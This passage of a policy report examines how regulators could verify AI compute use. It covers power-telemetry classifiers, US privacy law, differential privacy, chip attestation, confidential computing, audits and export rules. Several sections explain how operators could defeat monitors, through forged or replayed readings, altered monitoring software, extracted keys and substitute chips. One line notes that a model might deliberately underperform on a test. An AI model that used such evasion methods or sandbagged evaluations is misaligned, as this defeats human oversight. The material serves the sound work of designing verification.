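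Recovering a large model's weights would be far harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an observer with noise-free measurements. Building a working copy of an 11-layer image-recognition network took measurements from 20,000 runs, and even 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. The paper calls exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions an open problem. A data-center chip also works on many requests at once, often alongside thousands of other chips, so a meter on the building is very unlikely to reveal weights or text. A probe on each chip deserves more caution, because methods may improve and the probe could record far more than a regulator needs.

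### How US courts treat government access to records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it matters mainly when a government body demands a private operator's telemetry records or orders their collection. It doesn't stop the operator from studying its own telemetry. The Stored Communications Act separately restricts disclosure, even where the Constitution would allow it.

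In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators used subpoenas to get a man's cheques, deposit slips and statements from his banks. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate his Fourth Amendment rights, because the documents were the banks' own business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information in them. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the police generally needed a warrant. The majority emphasised that the records revealed a lot about a person's life and that phones create them automatically. But it called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

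Two months later, a federal appeals court considered electricity readings in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*. The city's public utility had installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. The court held that collecting the readings was a search, because the data could show when people were at home and what appliances they used. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant, because the utility was modernising its grid and not looking for crimes. The judges warned that shorter intervals, or easier access for the police, could change their conclusion.

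*Miller* fits billing records well, because an operator creates an invoice for its own purposes and the customer knows what it is buying. It fits detailed telemetry less clearly. A customer could argue that telemetry accumulates automatically, like the phone location records in *Carpenter*, and that readings every second are far more revealing than readings every 15 minutes. But the *Naperville* court relied on the special protection of the home, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that companies have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. The *Carpenter* argument would be stronger if the records exposed the conversations of a chatbot's users, who are individuals and did not choose the operator.

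Later decisions have mostly gone against customers. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a rider challenged a rule that made scooter-rental companies report their vehicles' locations to the city. An appeals court held that there was no search because riders had voluntarily shared their locations with the companies. The rule resembles a scheme in which cloud and data-center operators routinely report their customers' usage. In 2024, another appeals court applied *Miller* to tax authorities' demand for records of more than 14,000 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The reach of *Carpenter* also depends on *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police demands for the records of every phone near a crime, which the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear.

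Operators also have rights when the government demands their customer records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A federal judge relied on that case in 2019 to block a New York law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their hosts every month. But in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions. A duty to report only very large AI workloads would resemble the banking rules more closely than the New York law. None of these cases involved AI computing, so it is uncertain how a court would treat such a duty.

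### Coarser readings and shorter retention

An operator can reduce the risk by collecting only the data needed to answer a particular question. Monthly chip-hours are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, so a scheme that uses only that maximum does not need telemetry.

Recognising training requires more frequent readings, and taking them less often offers limited protection. Kimpson and colleagues found that a building's meter needs to take at least two readings a second to detect training reliably. Researchers identified individual models from seven to nine readings a second, which is not much faster, so there may be no sampling rate that reveals training but hides the model's identity.

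Measuring power further from the chips may protect customers' privacy more. A building's meter records a single series of readings for the whole site, while the studies that identified models mostly used readings from individual chips. But Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job used 90% of the power for AI work. A job that dominant is easier to detect because there is little other activity to mask it, but this also leaves its privacy less protected.

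A faster monitoring probe could discard more than 99% of its readings and still identify workloads. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well at 38,000 readings a second, because most of the useful information lay below about 20,000 cycles a second. The readings the probe kept would be much too infrequent to follow individual steps of a chip's clock, which run at around a billion a second. Horvath and colleagues relied on those steps to recover weights.

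Deleting readings promptly limits what a hacker could steal or a court could demand. It also keeps an observer from building a large collection of examples, and McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers kept improving with more data. But once the readings are gone, the regulator can't recheck a suspicious workload, and an honest customer can't use them to defend itself. A reasonable compromise would be to delete routine readings within days, keep those that triggered an alarm until the customer has had time to respond, and store only a short summary of each large workload for longer.

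### Sending only the classifier's answer

An operator could also run the classifier at the data center and send the regulator only its result. The 777,600 readings a day that Rahman and Tajdari's system collects from each chip would then stay on site. The regulator might need only a yes or no for each large job.

Reporting a separate probability for every 30 seconds could show when a job started, paused and finished. The exact probabilities might also differ between models. Reporting one answer per job would reveal much less, as long as the operator didn't attach the customer's chip count and hours of use.

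With this approach, the regulator has to trust the operator to run the right classifier on genuine readings. Mistakes are also harder to find, because the regulator can't examine the readings behind an answer. And every operator would need a copy of the classifier, which would make it harder to keep secret from anyone planning to disguise a training run.

Reporting thresholds keep most customers out of the system. If operators reported only customers with more than 10,000 chips, for example, the regulator would receive nothing about universities and small companies. Replacing names with code numbers would do little to protect the few customers above the threshold, because someone who follows the industry could probably guess which company had rented 60,000 chips in a particular region. Reporting a range, such as 50,000 to 100,000 chips, would give away less than an exact figure.

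### Why a total can identify a customer

Even a total can reveal a great deal when there are few customers. Suppose an operator reports that its customers used 100 units of computing in a month. The largest customer used 80, the second used 15 and all the others together used 5.

The second customer knows that it used 15, so it can subtract that from the total of 100 and conclude that its rival, the largest customer, used at most 85. The rival actually used 80, so this estimate is only about 6% too high. An outsider could conclude only that the largest customer used at most 100, which is 25% too high. A direct competitor therefore learns the most from the total, and also has the most use for the information.

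Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish figures on industries with few companies. A simple rule is to withhold any total with fewer than three contributors, but the example above would pass that test. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a total if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set share. The p-percent rule, which the US Census Bureau has used for economic statistics, addresses the subtraction directly. The agency withholds the total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest to within *p* percent:

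total − largest − second largest < (*p*/100) × largest

If *p* is 10, the left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so the agency would withhold the figure. If *p* is 5, the right side drops to 4 and the agency would publish it. Agencies often keep their value of *p* secret, because anyone who knew it could narrow down the hidden numbers.

Withholding one figure is often not enough. If an operator publishes a national total of 200 and regional totals of 60 and 40, anyone can calculate that the missing third region used 100. The operator has to withhold a second region's figure as well, even if it was harmless on its own. Changes in a total over time can also reveal a customer's usage. If the total jumps from 100 to 140 in the month when a developer announces a new contract, the difference probably shows the size of the contract.

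These rules would remove many of the most useful figures from a report on AI computing. Heim and Egan propose six-monthly figures for each region of the world. An operator could easily publish these for a region with hundreds of similar customers, but where one developer rented most of the chips, it would have to withhold the total or combine the region with another.

### What random noise costs

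The publisher can add a random amount to a total instead of withholding it. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to choose how much to add. It limits how far a change in one customer's data can alter the probability of any published result. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With ε equal to 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 2.7.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors less likely than small ones. The average size of the error, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, is:

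average error = largest change to hide / ε

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on what the publisher wants to hide and on the size of the market. Throughout the table below, the largest customer uses 80 units and ε is 1.

| What the noise is meant to hide | Average error | In a market of 100 units | In a market of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the largest customer used the service at all | 80 units | 80% | 0.8% |
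| Whether it used 80 units or 88 | 8 units | 8% | 0.08% |

In the small market, hiding the customer's presence makes the total almost useless. Hiding a 10% difference in the customer's usage leaves the total accurate enough to show rapid growth, but not a change of a few percent. In the large market, either protection reduces accuracy very little.

Noise protects customers less when reports are repeated. If usage stays the same and the operator adds fresh noise each month, anyone can average twelve reports and reduce the typical error about 3.5-fold. The simplest way to keep the original guarantee over the whole year is to make each month's noise twelve times larger, but this would raise the 8-unit error to 96 units, nearly as large as the total. A single annual figure would avoid this problem but arrive too late to help a regulator notice a 90-day training run. In a market with a few very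 large customers, a regulator that wants timely and accurate figures would therefore need to receive them in confidence and publish much less.

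## Hardware that signs readings or proves facts about a workload

A regulator that receives an operator's figures in confidence still has to decide whether to believe them, because the operator controls the machines that produce them. An operator hiding a training run could send readings from a cluster doing inference, and the regulator could not detect the substitution from the numbers.

If a chip digitally signed each reading with a secret key that nobody could extract, the verifier could check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody had changed it since. Nvidia's current chips can sign statements about their identity and firmware (their built-in software), but apparently not about how heavily they have been used.

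### Three protections for chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari list what their classifier would need to work against a dishonest operator. The monitoring program has to read the counters from a protected source, or the operator's software could return invented values. The chip has to sign the readings before sending them. Each signature must cover a fresh random number from the verifier, because otherwise the operator could record readings during inference and replay them during training. The hardware also has to confirm that the approved classifier is running, since the operator could install one that labels everything as inference.

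| Protection | What Nvidia's data-center chips have now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected source of readings | A startup check that allows only firmware signed by Nvidia | A usage log that the operator's software cannot alter |
| Signed transmission | A signing key built into each chip | Signatures on usage readings |
| Verified monitoring software | Signed evidence of which software started in a protected virtual machine | An approved monitoring program that runs there |

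Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that nobody can modify the firmware between the startup check and the chip's next reset. But genuine firmware does not protect a reading once it reaches the operator's software. Monfared and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters.

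Signing usage readings looks like a fairly small addition, because the chips already have a key and a way to send signed reports. Protecting the key from an operator that can take the chip apart would be much harder.

### What Nvidia's monitoring service signs

The closest product is Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and renters of Nvidia's data-center chips. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program on each machine streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists all nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, along with tensor-core activity and the traffic between chips. Nvidia therefore already receives the data needed to look for training wherever operators install the program.

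The service also checks each chip's integrity, daily or on request. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia describes signatures only for these checks, not for the usage readings. The monitoring program runs on the operator's machine and its code is public, so a dishonest operator could presumably run an altered copy that reports invented power figures while the chip still passes its integrity check. The signed checks don't cover Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

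Nvidia built the service for companies that want to find faulty chips and wasted capacity. These companies have no reason to falsify readings for their own use, so unsigned readings are good enough for that purpose.

In response to smuggling, Nvidia has also developed software that indicates which country a chip is in, according to Wccftech. TechSpot reports that the fleet dashboard shows chips' physical location. Nvidia's list of data includes each machine's public internet address but no separate location test. An internet address is weak evidence of location because an operator can route its traffic through another country.

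A chip's reply time is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The verifier would still need a signature to know which chip had answered. Installing Nvidia's software is also voluntary, so a smuggler can leave it out, and Nvidia states that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology.

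### Meters that belong to the auditor

A verifier can use its own instruments instead of relying on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares security features inside chips with network taps and power sensors outside them. The advantage of the outside devices is that inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, even insecure ones.

The disadvantage is that the verifier needs physical access. Somebody has to install the meter in the data center, then make sure that the operator doesn't move it or power some of the machines through another cable. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be developed, as do methods for predicting how much power a declared workload should use. A rival government's device could also be designed to spy on the operator's chips, so both sides would need to examine it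 before anyone installed it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data center and the outside world to record fingerprints of the traffic. A separate secure cluster could later rerun declared work to check that the outputs match. The device would make it harder to move a model out of the data center after a hidden training run, but it would not directly reveal the run itself.

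### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which keeps the operator from reading a customer's data, can also show an outsider which software started. On a server with Nvidia chips, it works roughly as follows:

1. The server's main processor starts the customer's virtual machine in an area of memory encrypted with a key that the operator's software never receives.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software that it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
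3. The processor signs this hash. The AI chip signs a similar report on its firmware.
4. The customer checks both signatures and compares the reports with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that unlocks its model and data, and the AI chip begins running programs.
6. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia builds a unique secret into each AI chip, and the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce its signing key. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia, much as a website's certificates connect it to an authority that a browser trusts.

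An outside verifier can check the same signed reports to learn which type of chip and firmware the customer used and which software started, without seeing the model or data. If that software is an ordinary operating system that lets the customer run anything, the verifier learns almost nothing about the workload. To prove something useful, the customer has to start a published program that does one known job and accepts no other code.

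The slowdown from the protection is tolerable on a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. The protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%, because in training the chips have to encrypt much more traffic between them. Poorly configured inference slowed by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they publish the configuration behind each one.

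They did not measure traffic between servers, so the overhead for a training run on thousands of chips is unknown. If it were also 10% to 13%, protection would add about $20 million to the 10²⁶-operation run priced earlier at $165 million. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the older H100 does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other chips, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

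### What the operator can still see

Confidential computing hides some telemetry as well as customer content. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the chip's detailed performance counters in confidential mode because somebody could use them to infer what the chip was doing. A small management processor in each server can normally report temperatures and performance counters to the operator without the customer's help, but in confidential mode the AI chip limits these reports to "anonymous card health-only" detail.

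Nvidia's white paper doesn't list the readings that remain available. Temperature seems likely to count as health information, but an operator would have to test whether it could still get power draw or memory use. An article in ACM Queue says the host keeps access to a limited set of controls for managing the chip. Customers can turn the performance counters back on in a developer mode, but the signed report shows when they have.

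The operator still has its billing records, rack power meters and network flow records. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection left energy use unchanged or slightly lower. A classifier based on an outside power meter might therefore still work, although they did not test one.

A program inside the customer's virtual machine can presumably read more, since Asad and Grunseid mention utilisation and power figures from chips in this mode. This suggests that current hardware could provide trustworthy telemetry if the customer ran an approved monitoring program in the protected area. The signed report would show that the program had started, and the operator could not alter the readings on the way because the link to the AI chip is encrypted. The virtual machine would also have to stop the customer's own code from interfering with the monitor.

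### Proving that a named evaluation ran

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for cases where a regulator wants to know how a model scored on a safety test, but the developer won't hand over the model and the auditor won't reveal the questions. The auditor keeps them secret in case the developer trains the model on them.

The auditor and regulator first agree on the test. A protected machine then starts from a public software image and creates a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt data for the machine with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which stays inside the machine. The machine's signed report covers both the software's hash and the public key, so the developer and auditor can check where their data will go before they send it.

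The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test. The machine decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the test in an isolated area. It outputs a single score and a signed statement that links the score to the two hashes, then publishes the statement in a public log.

The regulator now knows that a model with a particular hash got a particular score, without having seen the weights. When the developer later offers the model to the public from another protected machine, that machine can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This prevents the developer from testing a safe model and then deploying a different one.

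Schnabl and colleagues ran three tests of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their protected machines, rented from AWS, had no AI chips, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost about 48 times as much per token. Asad and Grunseid's later results suggest that newer AI chips would remove most of this cost. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version, so a regulator should check which version the developer deploys.

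The signature cannot show that the test was good, or that the model did not deliberately underperform. The regulator also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype was AWS. AWS also operates the machines, so a regulator that distrusted AWS would have little reason to trust the proof. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware. That would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of the systems could then expose the model.

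### Proving that nothing else ran

A signed test score does not show what the developer's other chips were doing. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared work matched its description from checking that a known data center did no undeclared work. A verifier also has to look for undeclared data centers, which signatures from the declared ones cannot reveal.

For a known data center, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests accounting for enough chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. A cluster of 40,000 H100s has 86.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 28 million chip-hours with 16-bit arithmetic, so the operator could rule out such a run by proving what the chips did for 60 million chip-hours. If the chips could have used 8-bit arithmetic, the minimum falls to 14 million and the operator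 would have to account for more than 72 million.

The operator also has to show that the declared work left the chips no spare capacity. A verifier could check this by rerunning samples of the work, but that requires a data center that both sides trust with the code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this requirement would be hard to meet.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security processors that would issue signed receipts for the data each AI chip handled. A verifier could combine the receipts to trace how a company produced a model. But the proposal leaves open how to detect when the output of a large, undeclared computation elsewhere is passed off as ordinary input, such as training data.

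### Attacks that the manufacturers exclude

Nvidia designed its protected mode to resist software attacks and basic physical ones, such as recording data passing between the processor and the AI chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The mode also cannot stop an operator from cutting a machine's power or network connection.

These exclusions are reasonable for a customer renting from a large cloud company, which has little to gain by dismantling its own servers. They matter much more to a verifier that suspects the operator, because the operator can work on a machine in private for months. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's protected areas, and have demonstrated practical, low-cost attacks on Nvidia's. An operator that extracted a signing key could produce false reports that looked genuine. Verifiers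 can reject reports from flawed hardware or software only after somebody discovers the flaw.

The arrangement of the machines also affects who the protection is for. In one of three arrangements that Nvidia describes, an AI lab controls the whole server and its software. This arrangement protects the lab's model from the data center's owner but assumes that the lab's own administrators can be trusted, so a regulator that suspected the lab would need a different one.

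Governments may not trust the manufacturers either. The signatures trace back to American companies, which a rival state might suspect of building in a secret weakness. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips. They expect that people could get around both chip-based methods and outside devices until much more research is done.

### Timed tests that need no trusted hardware

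Monfared and colleagues tried a method that requires no signature from the chip. The verifier sends the chip a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late.

They measured the overhead of four such tests over ten minutes while a language model was running:

| Test | What the chip has to do | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
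| Hash search | Try inputs until one produces a hash below a target | More power and memory use, noticeably slower model |
| Repeated squaring | Do a long series of multiplications, each needing the previous result | More power and memory use, noticeably slower model |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large grids of numbers on the tensor cores | More power and memory use, noticeably slower model |
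| Memory test | Process random data that must stay in the chip's memory | Negligible extra power or slowdown, but much less free memory |

The memory test stored 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart, the verifier requested a calculation that used the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory. A language model with 72 billion weights needed so much of the H100's memory that some of the data had to move out, and the delay was clearly visible.

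The memory test could help show that nothing else ran, since a chip full of a verifier's data has little room for a large model. But the data took up three-quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes, and few customers could spare that much memory, so the test is probably better suited to chips an operator has declared idle.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators, not proofs. They did not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure how often the tests would be wrong. A late answer shows only that the chip is busy, not whether it is training a model or running one.

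An operator could also answer a challenge from the wrong chip. Monfared and colleagues can distinguish one GPU model from another by small differences in rounding, but they cannot tell two H100s apart, so a spare H100 could answer the challenges while the suspected one trained a model. They accept this limitation, but a verifier trying to account for every chip would have to challenge all the declared chips at once so that none was free to answer for another. Even then, an operator could answer from undeclared chips.

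## Laws and rules on keeping and reporting usage records

A regulator can use an operator's records only if the operator keeps them and either must hand them over or agrees to. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to require cloud operators to report how much AI computing each customer does. The US proposed a similar requirement in 2024 but seems never to have adopted it. Most rules now in force either impose duties on the company that develops a model or require data centers to report their total energy use. The main exception is a US export rule of November 2026, which requires data centers abroad to find out who is behind their larger customers.

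| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Who has the duty, and to whom | Threshold | Are usage records enough to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | Ended January 2025 | Developers, to the US government | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Only for the amount of computing |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Ended January 2025 | Owners of large clusters, to the US government | 10²⁰ operations a second | An inventory of chips is enough |
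| Proposal on foreign cloud customers | Apparently never final | US operators and their foreign resellers, to the Commerce Department | Left to the Commerce Secretary | Only for part of the report |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Chip suppliers and foreign data centers, to the Commerce Department | About 750 H100s | For the number of chips, but not for who owns the customer |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers, to the European Commission | 10²⁵ operations | Only for the amount of computing |
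| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | Data-center operators, to an EU database | 500 kilowatts | Yes, with other building records |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Bill in Congress | Data-center operators, to the US Environmental Protection Agency | 50 megawatts | Only for energy |

### Executive Order 14110

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set separate duties for developers and for owners of computing clusters. Companies developing a model above the threshold, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the model's safety test results. An operator's records could have helped to check whether a model was above the threshold, but could not have helped to check the other information.

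The cluster duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This would include the operators of the biggest AI data centers. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

An operator could comply without usage records by multiplying its number of chips by their published speed. The report revealed nothing about any customer. The government would have learned where a large training run was possible, but not whether one was happening.

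The text was somewhat ambiguous because it counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only 51,000 with 8-bit numbers, so an operator with 70,000 could have argued that it had nothing to report. The single-site condition also excluded clusters spread over several data centers, which developers were already starting to use for training.

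In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning both duties into quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, still uses the 10²⁶ figure, but it also puts its duties on developers.

### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

The same order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud operators to report on their customers. A US operator would have to report when a foreign person used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would have to send similar reports to the US operator, which would pass them on.

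Until Commerce chose its own definition, the order treated a model as large enough to report only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. About 38,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days, but their peak speed is only 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 7.5 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers. Requiring both conditions therefore left a large gap, because an operator that rented those chips to a foreign customer for such a run would have had nothing to report.

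Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024. It would have required operators and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, which lawyers call a know-your-customer duty, and to report large training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Operators would have had a year after the rule became final to set up an identification program (Mondaq, 2024). Those with an approved program for detecting abuse could have avoided the identity checks, according to Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI*.

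The proposed training report would have identified the customer, using the operator's account records, and described the training run. The description included an estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. An operator could estimate the number of operations from its bills and look up the chip type, but it would have to ask the customer when the run would finish and how the customer protected the model's weights.

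### Whether an operator can know that a customer is training

The reporting duty depended on the operator having "knowledge" of a transaction. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code, so they could reasonably say that they seldom know what a customer is running. If the duty covered only what an operator happened to know, it would also give operators a reason not to find out.

The proposal partly avoided this problem. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, it covered any transaction that "results or could result" in the training of such a model. An operator can tell from its own billing records whether a customer has enough chips for a run of a given size, much as Heim and Egan had argued to Commerce.

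But a rule about what could happen would also cover customers who never train a model. A cautious operator would report a company that rents 40,000 chips to run a chatbot, because the company could use them to train a model instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about the proposed definition of a large AI model, which could have covered all sufficiently large models, even those unrelated to cyberattacks. How many customers operators had to report would have depended mostly on the technical threshold, which the proposal left to the Commerce Secretary.

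The identity checks raise a bigger privacy concern than the training reports. Only a handful of foreign customers could afford a run of 10²⁶ operations, but the checks would have covered every foreign customer, including somebody renting one small server. An operator can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to answer too. A rule aimed at AI could avoid most of these checks by requiring them only for customers who use more than a certain number of chips.

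The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, which appears not to have been finalized since. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks also rested on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could presumably revive them without a new order.

### Export controls and the May 2025 guidance

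US export controls took over part of this role, although they were written for goods that cross borders. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the operator sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this guidance widely cited. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips therefore seemed free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving China.

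In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned suppliers that they might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud operator if they knew the operator would use them to train a model for a company from China or another restricted country, and knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who knowingly supported such training could also break the rules.

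The statement set no compute threshold and did not call for regular reports. Usage records would have been of limited help in following it, because they can suggest that a customer is training a model but can't show that an army will use the model. A customer planning military use would also be unlikely to disclose it. A supplier that asked few questions was therefore unlikely to learn what would make it liable.

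### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the agency collected comments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in restricted countries. This applies regardless of what those companies use the computing power for. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

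The duty can also fall on the operator. A data center outside the US needs a license for the change of use if it starts renting already installed chips to such a company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 with 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) and the same with 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8), so the measure avoids the question of which number format to use, which Executive Order 14110 left open. The threshold comes to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets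 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is a low number for frontier training. At 34% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule is meant to limit access to computing of any kind, so it covers companies that run models as well as those that train them. An operator can tell from its billing records whether a customer is above the threshold, without assuming a utilisation figure or classifying the workload.

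The summaries word the limit differently, which matters when customers split their orders. National Law Review refers to access provided to "a company", while Jones Day refers to "entities". If the limit applies to each company separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers without a license. If it applies to all of them together, the data center would exceed the limit with the second customer.

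A customer's ownership is the hardest thing for an operator to establish, and usage records are little help. Under the rule, data centers should check whether people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, and chip suppliers should obtain and keep records of those checks. If a data center refuses to answer, the supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

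US export rules generally require companies to keep relevant records for five years, far longer than operators keep most telemetry. These would be records of sales and customer checks, and the published summaries include no requirement to keep power readings or network flow records. An investigator in 2028 who suspected an operator might therefore be able to find out exactly what it had asked its customers in 2026 but very little about what they had run.

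Two parts of the rule do depend on the kind of workload. Operators don't need a license for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, but they have to report to BIS that they are using the exception, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes. None of the classifiers described earlier was designed to distinguish recommender systems from other AI, so an operator would mostly have to rely on the customer's word.

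According to Jones Day, the rule also covers remote access used to train models for companies in restricted countries. For example, a firm in Singapore could train a model on rented chips and then give the model to a Chinese company. The operator might recognise the training from its telemetry and notice a large file leaving, but it could not tell from these who received the model or under what agreement.

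"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. A single alarm from a classifier would often not establish a high probability, since most alarms can be false when training is rare. An operator that received such an alarm and deliberately avoided asking about it would be in a weaker position, because knowledge is also inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts. An operator that never ran a classifier would have no alarm to explain, and the rule doesn't appear to require operators to run one.

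### Gaps in the remote-access rule

The license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover an American operator that rents a Chinese company chips that stay in a US data center. The January 2024 proposal would have covered this case. Until Commerce adopts that proposal or a similar one, a data-center operator in Malaysia may have to know more about its Chinese customers than an operator in Virginia does.

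BIS may also have to defend its authority. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. An operator facing a penalty would bring up the earlier guidance.

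Congress could settle the question through the annual defense bill. Lawmakers want to attach chip controls to it, and one candidate, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not passed the final text by 1 December.

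The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses worldwide but let approved companies build data centers abroad without a separate license for each. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that those companies would have had to report to BIS. The November rule keeps a narrower version of this arrangement. Advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless they are going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

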